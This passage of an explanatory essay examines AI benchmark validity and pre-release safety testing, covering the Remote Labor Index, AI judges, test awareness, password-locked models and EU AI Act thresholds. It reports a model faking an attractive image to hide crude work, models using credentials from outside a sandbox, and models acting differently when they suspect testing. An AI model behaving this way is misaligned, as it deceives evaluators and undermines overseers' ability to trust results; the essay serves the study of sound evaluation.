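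Task length doesn't explain the differences in scores well. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks and a much lower score than GDPval. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models don't fail more often on Remote Labor Index projects that took people longer, which is why the index's creators decided against calculating a time horizon of the kind METR reports. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe a short piece of music.

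The kind of output matters more. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, which suits language models, while a freelance project might require an animated advertisement or a 3D model of an engagement ring. APEX-Agents is difficult because its creators revised tasks to make them harder for models and mixed irrelevant files in with the useful ones, whereas GDPval supplies only the files a task needs.

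Brand and Burnham also suspected that the early Remote Labor Index results understated what the models could do. Models initially had one hour per project and little relevant software. By summer 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second copy of the model that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, and some of that gain must come from the better set-up. Claude Opus 4.5 already had the extra time and software but scored only about 4%, so those two changes alone don't explain the gain. Running the 2025 models again with the 2026 tools would help show how much came from the set-up and how much from better models.

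The newest scores are much higher. On 10 November, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 21.3% and Astra 20.8%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* from the Dutch outlet Welingelichte Kringen. Second and third place are one project apart out of 240. The choice of projects alone gives Fable 5.2's score a margin of about six points either way, so its lead is too large to be luck.

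Even so, the 41% is not a share of all remote work, because Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, physical labour or results that take months to judge. On GDPval, the best official score that Brand and Burnham give is still GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version with newer models, but its AI judge compares the models only with each other, so the resulting ranking can't show how often a model matches a professional. Fable 5.2 is behind Opus 5.5 in that ranking, although it beats Opus 5.5 almost two to one on the freelance projects.

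### What a score measures

A benchmark is valid if its score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. In the largest check of validity so far, *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the papers used statistical methods when comparing models, so readers usually couldn't tell whether a small lead was real. Many benchmarks were meant to measure something like "reasoning" or "harmlessness" without a settled definition, which makes it hard to say whether they succeeded.

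Errors in the questions add to this. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU questions were faulty, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. These errors mattered little when GPT-3 scored 44%, but they affect a large part of the roughly 10% that remains for models scoring around 90%. OpenAI found the same problem when it audited SWE-bench, a programming benchmark.

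The judge can also be wrong. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed overall with human evaluators on older models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while people scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. It did rank the models in roughly the right order. For one floor plan, GPT-5.5 had produced a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. A judge has to inspect the 3D file to notice this, and current models are still poor at operating such software.

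Models also increasingly recognise tests. In Andon Labs's Vending-Bench, a model tries to run a simulated vending-machine business at a profit. Mowshowitz relays Andon's report that Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark, treated customer complaints and failing suppliers as likely traps, placed small, cautious orders, and did poorly. Some commentators replied that the model was right, since the events were part of a test. If so, its score may not predict how it would run a business it treated as real.

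### Testing before release

These problems matter most when a company tests whether a model is safe to release. If the model succeeds at a dangerous task without having memorised the answer, testers know it has the ability, but a model that fails might still succeed with different prompts, a different harness or a bigger budget.

Suppose testers give a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If it has the ability, their test will reveal it 40% of the time, and if not, the test will never appear to reveal it. After a failed test, the chance that the model has the ability is

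0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) ≈ 20%

That is little reassurance. A test that would reveal the ability 90% of the time would lower the chance to about 4%. These numbers are invented, but low scores have misled people in this way. In July 2026, a tester using the official harness would have concluded that Sol could hardly play unfamiliar games.

One remedy is to fine-tune the model on the task before testing it. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues tried this in 2024 with models they had trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the hidden ability. The method works less well when nobody can supply good demonstrations, which is a problem for testing abilities beyond those of human experts.

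Testing how a model would choose to behave, as well as what it can do, is harder when the model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic ran the model behind Fable 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to contain it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for a predecessor, Mythos 5. It also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, so some of the improvement could come from behaving better when observed. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, and it also relies on internal records and outside testers, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute.

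Testers also have to decide in advance what result would matter. Mowshowitz complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on biological risk without making clear what higher number would have crossed its threshold, though he agreed with Anthropic's decision. If nobody sets a number beforehand, a series of small increases may never trigger a response.

Lawmakers also had to deal with models built for no particular task. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by intended purpose, such as screening job applicants, which works for systems built for a specific use. Before adopting the Act in 2024, legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models, which the Act defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

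The EU AI Act doesn't say how many tasks a model must perform to count as general-purpose, or how to test for them. The Commission's 2025 guidelines therefore use computing power instead. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that exceeds this threshold but only transcribes speech does not count, because its range is too narrow. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may pose systemic risks, and its developer must evaluate it, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Computing power is easy to check beforehand, but it is a crude measure of what a model can do, and it leaves out any capabilities that a better harness adds later.

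### What thorough testing costs

Testing of this kind is expensive for a university group, but companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model have little reason to object to the cost. HELM's 2022 runs required about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours on graphics processors. Running Fable 5 on the whole Remote Labor Index could cost up to $36,000, at $150 per project, and with three evaluators per project, people would also have to make 720 judgements.

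A stronger objection is that human grading is slow. Scale Labs concedes that manual grading makes it hard to test new systems often, and companies now release models within weeks of each other. An AI judge ranks models fairly well, so it can help between full tests, but claiming that a model can do a certain share of the work still requires paid human judges.

Others object that a very elaborate harness tests the engineers who built it more than the model. The objection has some merit when comparing companies, and ARC Prize responds by publishing both scores, clearly labelled. It has less merit for safety testing, because people who want to misuse a model can build harnesses too. They can spend months experimenting after the release, while testers may have had only a few weeks.

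Nobody can test everything a model can do, and a regulator who demanded it would get either no releases or a meaningless certificate. Testers can still put most of their effort into the few abilities that would change the decision to release, such as help with biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, though they will miss any they didn't think of. They also can't foresee every way of using a model. When someone finds a much better way after release, the old low scores are no longer much evidence of what the model can't do, and testers should test it again.
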